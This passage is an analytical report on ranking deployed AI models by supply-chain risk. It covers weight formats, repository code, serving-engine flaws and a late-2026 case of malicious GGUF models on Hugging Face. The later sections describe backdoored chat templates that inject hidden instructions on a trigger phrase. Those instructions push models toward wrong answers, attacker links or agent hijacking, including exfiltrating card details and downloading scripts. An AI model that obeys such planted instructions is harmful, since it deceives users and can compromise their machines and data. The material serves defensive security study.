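# Ranking deployed AI models by supply-chain risk: file format, signatures, provenance, scans and dependency age

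## What a deployed model is made of and what a ranking compares

A deployed AI model consists of files and the software that reads them. Most organisations download the files from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish models, and install the software from public collections of packages. Supply-chain risk is the chance that something obtained this way will cause harm, either because an attacker has tampered with it or because it contains a flaw that an attacker can use later.

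The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on the AI supply chain. It lists five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the guidance in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released it a day later under the title *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

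An organisation that runs many models may want to rank them by supply-chain risk so that its security staff know which to deal with first. One method scores each model on five signals (file format, signature coverage, provenance, scan history and the age of its software dependencies) and combines the results into a composite score. Whether that score is meaningful depends on what the files and the software do, most of which can be illustrated with a single real model.

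### The files of one model

A repository is the folder where a publisher keeps a model's files. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists all 37 files in the repository for a compressed version of a language model with 30 billion parameters.

| Part | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with their index and companion files | 21 | 30.4 GB |
| Configuration | 3 | 5 KB |
| Tokenizer | 3 | 16.5 MB |
| Chat template | 1 | 10 KB |
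| Repository code (Python) | 3 | 95 KB |
| Documentation | 5 | 81 KB |
| Checksums | 1 | 3 KB |

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they take up nearly all the space. NVIDIA splits them over ten files, and an index maps each parameter to the file that contains it. The files are in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a short header. Files in the older pickle format can run code when a program opens them.

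The configuration describes the model's shape, such as its number of layers and the size of its vocabulary. Its model type entry determines which Python code the loading software uses to build the model, as Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* explains. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces because a language model works only on numbers.

The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Models need it because they only continue a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One expects bracketed instruction markers around each user message and the other expects a label before each speaker's turn, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's format. Templates can also contain logic. Nemotron's template, for example, has a flag that switches step-by-step reasoning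 on or off. Anyone who can edit the template can therefore change what the model reads, and so how it behaves, without changing the weights.

The checksums are short fingerprints of the files, used to confirm that a download arrived intact. They offer little protection against an attacker who controls the repository, because the attacker can replace the checksums along with the files.

One model name can refer to several different sets of files. NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists five versions of the model, from 18.04 to 58.84 gigabytes. Publishers also keep editing models after release. Palo Alto Networks' version log for Google's Gemma 4 31B includes at least three separate corrections to the chat template. A ranking therefore has to compare specific versions so that readers can tell which files it ranked.

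### Repository code and the trust_remote_code setting

The remaining three files are Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, already contains the code for many model designs. Nemotron combines several kinds of layer in an unusual arrangement, and NVIDIA ships its own code to build it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain that publishers do this because a configuration file cannot express a new mechanism, and without the code every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. They counted 36,697 repositories with custom code among the 2,107,935 on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent. That count is probably too high, because it included any repository containing a Python file with one of a few names typical of custom code.

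The trust_remote_code setting controls whether such code runs, and it is off by default. When a user turns it on, Transformers downloads, imports and runs the Python files on the user's machine, with the same rights as any other program the user starts. Hostile code in those files could read stored passwords or open a connection to an attacker. In its documentation, Hugging Face advises using the setting only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

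That condition is demanding because Nemotron's two main Python files total 94 kilobytes, or more than two thousand lines at forty characters a line. NVIDIA still turns the setting on in its instructions for all four programs it documents for running the model. Reading the code once is also not enough, because Transformers fetches the newest state of a repository by default. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends specifying a revision by its commit hash, the identifier of one saved state, so that the code cannot change after the review.

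The third Python file (798 bytes) reaches the server through a separate option. In NVIDIA's instructions for one of the four programs, the operator downloads the file and names it in that option, so a reviewer who checked only trust_remote_code would miss it.

Users often misunderstand the `trust_remote_code` setting. In about 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found that some people thought it only allowed metadata to load, and others confused it with pinning a revision. Copying a repository to a local disk does not make its code safer, but Transformers once trusted one kind of script in local folders and ran it without asking. The change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* ended that exception.

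### The software that loads and serves the model

The files do nothing until a program loads them. In production, that program is usually a serving engine, which keeps the model in memory and answers requests. The recent history of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, shows that refusing to run repository code protects a user only if the software enforces that refusal.

According to the security company Intruder, vLLM from version 0.10.1 until a fix in 0.14.0 ran Python code from a model's repository at start-up without checking the trust_remote_code setting. A related flaw lasted until version 0.18.0. The code for two model families turned the setting on for some sub-components even when the user had explicitly turned it off, according to *CVE-2026-27893* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), dated 26 March, rates this flaw's severity at 8.8 out of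 10, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* attributes it to incomplete fixes for two earlier flaws.

NVIDIA's instructions for Nemotron require vLLM 0.12.0 or later, and version 0.12.0 falls inside both affected ranges. This changes little for Nemotron, whose users switch the setting on anyway, but it matters for any other model that the same installation loads. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* confirms that the later flaw affects two of the company's commercial products. Red Hat sensibly advises customers to load only trusted models, but users who had switched the setting off presumably did not want to rely on trust.

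### Five harms and the signals meant to reveal them

The most direct harm comes from code that runs when the model is loaded, whether from a pickle file or from repository code. This code gives the attacker control of the machine before the model produces any output.

Altered weights change a model's answers without harming the machine it runs on. The worst kind of alteration is a backdoor, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes as a hidden trigger that leaves the model performing normally until the trigger appears in its input. Safetensors does not prevent this, because a file with altered weights is still a valid Safetensors file.

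Poisoned training data can have the same effect, but the attacker acts earlier and the publisher may be innocent. NVIDIA declares 141 datasets for Nemotron, many of them partly generated by other companies' models. An attacker who corrupted one of those sources would not need access to NVIDIA.

In their threat model, Siddiq and colleagues describe two main ways to impersonate a publisher. An attacker may copy a harmless model, add malicious code and publish the copy as an improved version. The attacker may instead hijack the real publisher's account, so that the name, verified badge and download count are genuine and only the files are fake.

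Finally, the loading software can have flaws, such as those in vLLM. A model from an honest publisher may still run on an engine that a malicious file could exploit if loaded later.

Each of the five signals bears on some of these harms:

- **File format** shows whether opening the weights can run code, and so concerns the first harm.
- **Signature coverage** is the share of the deployed files whose signature, by the expected signer, the organisation has verified; it should expose impersonation and any alteration made after signing.
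- **Provenance**, the record of a model's base model, training data and later changes, is the main defence against poisoned data and also helps to unmask false copies.
- **Scan history** records which scanners examined which version, when and with what result, and should reveal hostile code of a kind that the scanners recognise.
- **Dependency age** measures how far the installed packages lag behind their newest releases, as a rough guide to unrepaired flaws in the loading software.

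In places, these signals match the risks only loosely. If "file format" covers only the weights, Nemotron gets full marks for using safetensors even though its users also run two thousand lines of repository code. An attacker who hijacks an account may be able to sign as well as publish. Recent packages are not always safer. The joint guidance mentions an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024, so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software. None of the signals involves checking the weights for a backdoor, so at best they narrow down who had the opportunity to insert one.

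### Three questions inside one score

Reviewers need a ranking because they don't have time to read all the code, trace all the data and test every model. Siddiq and colleagues call manual review impractical for a hub of over two million models, and a company with forty models and two security engineers has the same problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers still have to decide what to read first when they use automated analysis. When these researchers ran Bandit, a program that looks for insecure patterns in Python, over the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, it flagged 2,824 of them, but 78 per cent of the individual findings concerned a minor coding habit.

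A score that helps with this decision tends to merge three questions: how likely it is that someone has compromised the model, how much the organisation does not know about it, and how bad a compromise would be.

The first two are easy to confuse. A missing signature is not evidence of tampering, since most honest publishers could leave a file unsigned out of habit, but it removes one way of ruling tampering out. Suppose (the figures are invented) that reviewers have read every file of model A and put the chance of hostile code at 2 in 1,000, and that they give model B the same figure as a guess. Another day spent reviewing B could change its figure a lot in either direction, while another day on A would probably change nothing. B should therefore come first in a ranking meant to direct the reviewers' time, but the two should rank equally if the purpose is to decide which model to shut down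 tonight.

The five signals provide almost no information about how much damage a compromised model could do. They describe the model and its software, whereas the damage depends mostly on the deployment. A model with a dubious history that drafts slogans on an isolated machine may deserve less attention than a well-documented one that can access customer records and send payments. An organisation has to get details of the deployment from other sources and add them to the ranking.

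The difference between not knowing about a risk and the risk being likely is clearest for a model that the organisation reaches only through a provider's API, which receives and returns text. Nemotron is also available this way. In Microsoft's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano NIM microservice*, the customer uses a web address and a key, and can read the declared facts about the training data. The customer cannot see the format of the files on the provider's servers, verify their signatures, scan them or date the packages around them. Four of the five signals are therefore blank, and the customer has to trust the provider about provenance. These blanks do not show whether the model is dangerous. The customer is better off in one respect, because any code that runs on loading runs on the provider's machines. However, a backdoor in the weights would still affect the customer, as would a breach at the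 provider that exposed the customer's data.

### What the joint guidance asks of deployers

For both kinds of model, the agencies say organisations should require and maintain an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. Organisations should also check hashes and signatures, prefer formats that cannot execute code, and keep a registry of the versions they have tested and approved. The agencies also recommend applying security patches promptly and using model scanners, though they warn that the scanners' effectiveness can be hard to verify. For third-party services, which include models behind an API, they suggest writing security requirements and audit rights into the contract. They note that a valid signature proves that the data match what the source published, but does not show what happened before publication.

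Each of the five signals has a counterpart in these recommendations, but the full text, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, contains no points, weights or method for ranking models. It leaves organisations to set priorities by their own risk assessment. When the agencies do say what should come first, they choose suppliers and components "responsible for critical cyber security functions". That criterion is about consequence, the one question of the three that the five signals barely address.

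## File format and a widely used pickle model

File format is the easiest of the five signals to collect, since file names usually show it. It is less clear how well the format indicates risk. A useful test case is lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student (distilbert-student), a small language model that sorts text in several languages by sentiment. The training log on its model card, Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, dates from May 2023 and shows the program saving the weights as pytorch_model.bin, a pickle file. Users have downloaded the model more than 655,000 times, although a scanner has flagged it for running arbitrary code on loading.

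### Why a pickle can run code and safetensors cannot

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a pickle file is a small program, whose instructions an interpreter inside Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions create or arrange plain values, such as numbers and lists. Others import a function or class by name, or call it with arguments taken from the file. Python needs these because many objects can only be rebuilt with code from the library that defined them. But ordinary pickle loading doesn't limit which functions a file can name. A file can call os.system, which runs operating-system commands, as easily as it can call the function that rebuilds a tensor (an array of numbers).

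*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions in an ordinary model file beside those in a doctored copy. The ordinary instructions name the model's class and fill in its contents. The doctored copy first calls exec, Python's function for running code supplied as text, to run a command that deletes every file on the machine, and the instructions for the real model follow. With a less noticeable command, the user would get a working model and no sign that anything else had happened.

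A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the tensors with their names and data types. The rest of the file contains the tensors' values. The loader reads the list and copies the values into memory. Unlike pickle, the format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so an attacker who controls the whole file can choose only what numbers it contains. A bug in the loader could still cause trouble, but Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

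Safetensors does not store the model's design, so code that runs on loading can still come in through the repository's code or configuration. When Siddiq and colleagues ran a second analysis tool, Semgrep, over the custom code on Hugging Face, unsafe loading of saved objects made up 65 per cent of the weaknesses in its classified findings. A model with safetensors weights may therefore come with Python code that opens a pickle. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three Python libraries that read configuration from a model's metadata in a way that allowed arbitrary code to run, regardless of the format of the weights.

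### Where distilbert-student has gone

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found 594 references to distilbert-student in 449 public GitHub repositories. Five of those repositories also publish container images (packaged software ready to run on a server). The model also appears in 82 Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face, and other people have fine-tuned it into 24 further models.

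These figures measure exposure, and they overstate the number of machines that open the pickle. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's name in source code does not prove that the program loads the model. One of their examples is Activepieces, an office automation platform that uses distilbert-student in its Hugging Face plug-in and includes the plug-in in its published container images. The file they cite is written in TypeScript, which has no built-in pickle loader. The plug-in presumably sends text to a hosted copy of the model, in which case the Activepieces server never opens the pickle.

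The Spaces open the file on Hugging Face's servers, so hostile code in it would start there and not on the visitor's computer. It could still read or alter whatever the visitor typed. Nguyen and colleagues found some Spaces that load the model directly and call this a plausible attack route, but they do not report that anyone has used it.

The 24 descendants have 11,925 downloads between them. Hugging Face's *distilbert-new2* describes one fine-tuned descendant, which names distilbert-student as its base model and lists its training data as unknown. Only four of the 24 have moved to safetensors, and the rest kept the old format. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original problem may have spread to these models, and note that several trigger warnings about the functions their pickles import. But fine-tuning does not normally copy the parent's file. Someone fine-tuning the model loads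 the parent, which would run any hostile code on their machine, then trains it and saves the new weights to a new file. Unless the hostile code was written to interfere with saving, it would not be in the new pickle. The warnings may also have an innocent cause, since Kellas and colleagues found that people often publish fine-tuned models with an extra pickle holding the training settings.

It is also unclear what the flag on distilbert-student means. Palo Alto Networks lists the warning, PAIT-PYTCH-100, as arbitrary code execution detected at load time and grades it "unsafe", which is a stronger claim than a complaint about the format. For ordinary pickles, Protect AI uses a lower grade, "suspicious", for code that its scanner could not conclusively identify as malicious (*PAIT-PKL-101*). Nguyen and colleagues describe the flagged files as confirmed malicious, but they rely on the label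 and do not say what the code in distilbert-student does. An organisation that uses the model can check with Fickling, a tool that lists the functions a pickle would call without running them.

### What the study of 16,977 models found

Distilbert-student was one of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database in January 2026. The flags came from automatic scans and covered unsafe loading, backdoors and unsafe operations at run time. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find its descendants and Spaces.

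| Where the flagged models appear | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The search missed programs that build a model's name while running, so the real reach is probably wider. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 references, is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. The flagged model with the most direct descendants is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from its official publisher, Ultralytics. Neither looks like the work of an attacker, which is a reason to be cautious about the whole list.

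The researchers then studied how developers use the flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, and replaced every flagged name with the same marker. They built a graph from each file showing how the marker moves through the code, then used an algorithm to find the most common structures in the graphs. It found 809 patterns, of which 195 remained after the researchers removed those contained in larger ones.

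They sorted these patterns into four groups. In the first, the code passes the model's name straight to a loading function. In the second, it stores the name in a variable first, and in the third, it sends the name through another function. In the fourth, an "if" statement decides whether to download or load the model, for example by checking whether a copy is already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash, signature or origin. This suggests that most developers leave such checks to the loading library, although the method finds common habits and would miss the minority of projects that make the checks themselves.

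Nguyen and colleagues also counted 533 places where code using Transformers, PyTorch or Ultralytics could open a flagged file unsafely. In 272 of these, the developer had called a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had turned it off or not specified it.

That second figure needs to be corrected for the installed version of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode called weights_only, which Kellas and colleagues report has been on by default since version 2.6. Code that loads a pickle without setting this mode is therefore unsafe with an older version and fairly safe with a recent one, so the same pickle and code can carry different risks on two servers.

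### How common each format is

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted file formats among the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9 per cent contained a pickle, and 21 per cent offered the model only as a pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion downloads a month. These shares have probably shifted in the year and a half since.

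Model repositories tend to keep their old pickle files. Casey and colleagues studied repositories created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and still active in 2024. Of those that added safetensors, 98.7 per cent also kept the old PyTorch file. Hugging Face runs a tool that converts models and offers the results to their owners, but as of August 2024 owners had not answered 83.5 per cent of those offers. Some owners who did respond reported that converted files failed to load or gave worse results. Hugging Face has since offered safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*. This might in time bring the format closer to PyTorch's defaults.

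"Uses safetensors" is an ambiguous entry in a ranking if the repository has both formats, so the entry should describe the file that the organisation's software opens. Converting a pickle to safetensors also carries risk, because the converter has to load the pickle first. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use that step to hijack Hugging Face's conversion service. An organisation that converts a doubtful file should do so on an isolated machine. Conversion removes code that runs on loading, but it copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them.

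### Formats and loading modes in between

Several formats store more than weights but are designed to be safer than pickle. One is ONNX, which many frameworks can read and which describes a model as a graph of operations drawn from a fixed list. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, consider arbitrary code execution unlikely under that limit, although external libraries can add operations to the list. But Casey and colleagues include ONNX among the formats open to code injection. Kellas and colleagues thought some of its operations could be abused in particular settings, though they knew of no real attack. That seems the best reading, and on that reading ONNX is much safer than pickle and slightly less safe than safetensors.

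Keras, another widely used library, saves a model as an archive with a description in JSON, a plain text format for data. Its safe_mode setting is meant to stop hostile code, and it is on by default. Digregorio and colleagues got past it in three ways:

- They wrote a description that named subprocess.run, a Python function for starting other programs, as one of the model's layers. Keras checked only that it was a function and ran it during loading. Version 3.9 restricted the modules that a description can name.
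- They then used functions inside Keras itself, which the new rule still allowed, to switch safe mode off and load a second, hostile model.
- They gave Keras a file in its older HDF5 format. Keras accepted the safe_mode setting and ignored it without a warning, until version 3.11.3.

The same researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced as a safer way to share models from the scikit-learn library. In two of them, Skops checked one name in the file and then acted on another. In the third, it fell back on a pickle-based loader without warning. All six flaws let an attacker run code, and the developers have fixed them.

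JSON cannot run anything by itself, but a library that uses it to choose which Python objects to build raises the same questions of trust as a pickle loader. Google's security team reached a similar view during the exchange over Keras, telling the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

Users tend to trust safe mode, even though Digregorio and colleagues had already broken it. The researchers showed loading code to 53 people with experience of sharing models. With safe mode off, 44 of them worried about arbitrary code, compared with only eight when it was on. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

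PyTorch's weights_only mode still reads pickles, but it lets the file call only a short list of approved functions, and the model's design has to come from elsewhere. In versions up to 2.5.1, a serious flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even with the mode on. Version 2.6 fixed it. Digregorio and colleagues report no new way around the mode.

### Opening pickles under restrictions

In daily use, weights_only blocks many harmless files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and in 15.4 per cent at least one file needed a function that was not on the approved list. Users can extend the list, but they have to judge each addition themselves. Some libraries turn the mode off instead. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this so that its own models will load. A user with the newest PyTorch may therefore be unprotected without having changed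 a setting.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list of allowed functions for each kind of model. It reads the source code of the library that defines the model to work out which functions a harmless file would need. When a program later opens a pickle, PickleBall replaces Python's usual loader and blocks calls to functions that aren't on the list. If a file refers to an unlisted function without calling it, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and stops only if the program tries to use it. For the 16 libraries in the trial, each list allowed between 61 and 64 functions. The median time to create a list was 14 seconds, and the slowdown in loading was negligible.

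The researchers tested PickleBall against weights_only and two scanners, using 252 models that they believed harmless and 84 malicious ones.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch weights_only | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 44 | 252 (100%) |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious file, whereas the scanners let some through. The scanners use lists of forbidden functions, so an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. A loader that uses a list of permitted functions instead errs by rejecting harmless files.

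PickleBall's success rate varied widely between libraries. It opened all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, but only 15 of the 51 YOLO11 models, mostly because those files use inconsistent names for the same functions. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. A perfect score against 84 known malicious files does not rule out a new attack that succeeds. Kellas and colleagues leave open the possibility that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do something harmful under either restricted loader.

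### From "pickle" to "dangerous"

If nearly half of the popular repositories contain a pickle, most pickles must be harmless, or the hub would be unusable. The 16,977 flagged models are less than one per cent of the more than two million on Hugging Face, and some of the flags are doubtful. Scanners also miss some malicious files, so the true number is unknown, but nothing suggests that it is close to the number of pickles.

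A pickle file is only weak evidence that a model is malicious. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face are pickles, but about 45 per cent of popular repositories also contain one. If one model in 1,000 were malicious (an invented figure), finding a pickle would raise the chance to about one in 450. Finding no pickle at all would lower it almost to nothing, at least for the kinds of attack seen so far, so safetensors is good evidence that the weights will not run code.

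The format still matters to a ranking because it limits what an attacker could do. If someone hijacked the account behind distilbert-student, they could replace the pickle with one that takes over every machine that loads it with unrestricted unpickling. If the model used safetensors weights and no repository code, the attacker would have to alter the model's behaviour or find a flaw in the loading software.

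The most a hostile file can do when loaded depends on the loader as much as on the file, so the ordering is based on both. It runs from the lowest limit to the highest.

| Place | Format and loader | What a hostile file can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safetensors | Supply altered weights |
| 2 | ONNX | Use operations from a fixed list, or others if the user has added them |
| 3 | Pickle with a restricted loader (PickleBall, or weights_only in PyTorch 2.6 or later) | Call approved functions |
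| 4 | Keras with safe mode on, or Skops, in current versions | Name components for the library to rebuild, a step that attackers could exploit until recent fixes |
| 5 | TensorFlow's SavedModel | Read files or use the network when the model runs |
| 6 | Pickle with no restrictions, or Keras with safe mode off | Run any code |

GGUF ranks near the top for loading safety, although it also carries a chat template and can hold hidden data. The order of second and third place is the least certain because it rests on comparing a lack of known attacks on ONNX with one repaired flaw in PyTorch. SavedModel ranks above unrestricted pickle because Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks on it, although its own developers call it insecure for untrusted models.

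Distilbert-student's place in this order depends on how the server loads its pickle file. It ranks sixth if the server loads the file without restrictions and third if the server uses weights_only, provided the file opens in that mode. An inventory that records only the file extension doesn't show which way a server loads the file.

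## Malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face in November 2026

A safe format limits what a file can do when a program loads it, but a model can still do harm once it starts answering. In late November 2026 a researcher reported five malicious models on Hugging Face, all in GGUF, a format that stores a model's weights, settings and chat template in a single file. Many people use it to run models on their own computers. None of the five attacked the machine on loading. Two hid a Windows trojan and showed users a command that would start it, and three tried to make AI agents download and run a script.

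Düzgün published *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) on 27 November through Malspark, a small security project. The scan took place the day before and covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks down the downloads by model.

| Account | Model | Attack | Downloads by 27 November |
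|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | Hidden trojan, and a template that makes the model show a command | 1,488 |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | The same | 458 |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model | Template that misdirects agents | 482 |

In the report's title, Düzgün describes these 2,428 downloads as victims, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had altered them to refuse fewer requests. Such versions often come from someone other than the original maker, so users have to trust that person's changes.

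### What others have confirmed

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, includes a partly independent check. On 29 November, Hugging Face's API listed all five repositories as disabled. KIberblick also found a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads, in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The copy's hash matched the one Düzgün published. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy. By then, the download count had reached 2,807.

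So the repositories existed, Hugging Face acted against them, and at least one of the files was still in circulation. But KIberblick did not download the model or examine its contents. The description of the trojan and the history of the template changes still depend on Düzgün's account.

The claim that there were only five such models is the weakest part. According to Faisal, the GGUF repositories alone held 2.56 petabytes of weights, too much for a small project to read in a day. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says that Düzgün's scanning tool can check the beginning and end of a file remotely, and the full scan presumably worked the same way. If so, it would have missed anything hidden among the weights. *Canary*, an unsigned audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, claims to have found 24 malicious templates. It may use a broader definition of "malicious", but its higher count is a reason to treat five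 as a minimum.

### Why loaders ignore data after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the chat template. Another table lists the tensors and their locations, and the weights come last. To load the model, a program such as llama.cpp looks up each tensor in the table and reads it from that location. It does not need to read past the end of the last tensor. Any data there have no effect on the model's answers, and the program gives no warning about them.

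The attacker behind Mir2k put an 11.47-megabyte Windows program in this space. A program that size would add only about 0.2 per cent to a five-gigabyte model. According to KIberblick's summary of Düzgün's analysis, the program steals saved passwords from three browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets and can record keystrokes and the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

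The safetensors loader rejects such a file because it checks that the tensors listed in the header fill the rest of the file exactly. A program added at the end makes the file longer than the header allows, so loading stops with an error. The check doesn't detect malware hidden in the weights. Düzgün points to EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. That method doesn't change the file's length, so a safetensors file could carry malware in the same way.

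In either format, hidden data do nothing until another program extracts and starts them. Mir2k's attacker relied on a careless user to trigger this. The altered chat template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Copying and running that command would start the trojan. People who run models locally often ask them for commands, so some would probably run this one.

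### Why a chat template can do harm in any format

Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, but keep them in a separate file, as Nemotron does. An attacker can edit that file as easily as the template in a GGUF file.

Templates can do harm in two ways, the first of which is by running code on the machine. Most templates use Jinja, a small programming language, and some software has run Jinja without a sandbox to keep scripts away from the operating system. llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2024-34359. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a scanner warning for this danger.

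The second way is to add text to the conversation, as the November templates did. A sandbox can't prevent this, because adding text is a template's normal job. In the timdedid models, the template inserted a fake system instruction whenever a message contained the words "What is". The instruction was for an agent (a program that lets a model act through tools such as a command line) to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

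Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, had described poisoned templates sixteen months earlier. In June 2025 it informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes another program for running local models. Both indicated in their replies that they did not consider the problem a vulnerability in their platforms, and they left users to vet the models. Pillar Security also warned that an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. Reviewers should therefore read the template in the file their server loads.

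### How well altered templates work

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged but altered the chat templates, which produced exactly the same text as the originals unless the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase. When it did, the template placed a hidden instruction ahead of everything else the model read.

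In the first experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, using the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger.

| Model family | Correct with clean template, no trigger | Correct with altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
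| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of all models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

In the two remaining conditions, accuracy differed from the clean result by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. One model, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, correctly answered "a priest" under the clean template but gave the wrong answer, "a medical doctor", under the altered one.

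These figures mostly show how reliably the models follow instructions. A model that reliably follows its operator's instructions will also follow a hidden instruction that seems to come from the operator. The figure for the largest Llama model fell to 0.2 per cent.

Another hidden instruction told the models to include a web address of the attacker's choice. They did so in about 90 per cent of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded. Without the trigger, no model produced the address. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests with three of the models on four serving engines, including vLLM and Ollama. The success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average, because each engine applies the template before the model processes any input.

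The results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the altered template got Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's task in 60.9 per cent of triggered runs, GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B in only 19.2 per cent. In most of the runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues do not credit Qwen3 with better defences. The timdedid models were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, smaller than any the researchers tested as an agent, so they may have been poor at carrying out the attack.

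In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the checkout form. It then completed each purchase normally, so the customer would have noticed nothing.

Defences against hostile text in web pages and emails did little, because the template's instruction does not arrive through those channels. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks outside content as untrusted, had no measurable effect. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced Mistral-8B's hijacking rate from 83.0 to 36.2 per cent, but the agent could no longer complete any of its legitimate tasks.

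Trying out a model before deployment would probably expose a trigger as common as "What is", but would be much less likely to reveal one that depends on a checkout form. Reading the template is more reliable because the added conditions are visible there, as Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out. Most models also share a template with many others. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. A reviewer can therefore compare a model's template with the original publisher's and read only the differences.

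### A fake Llama model and an upload with no weights

Three days before Düzgün's report, the software security company JFrog described a case of hostile repository code, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. On 24 November a new account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which posed as a version of Meta's Llama model. Its configuration pointed the loading software to the attacker's Python files, which would run before any weights loaded if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The attacker put the same code in two pickle files and also tried to escape the sandbox through the chat template.

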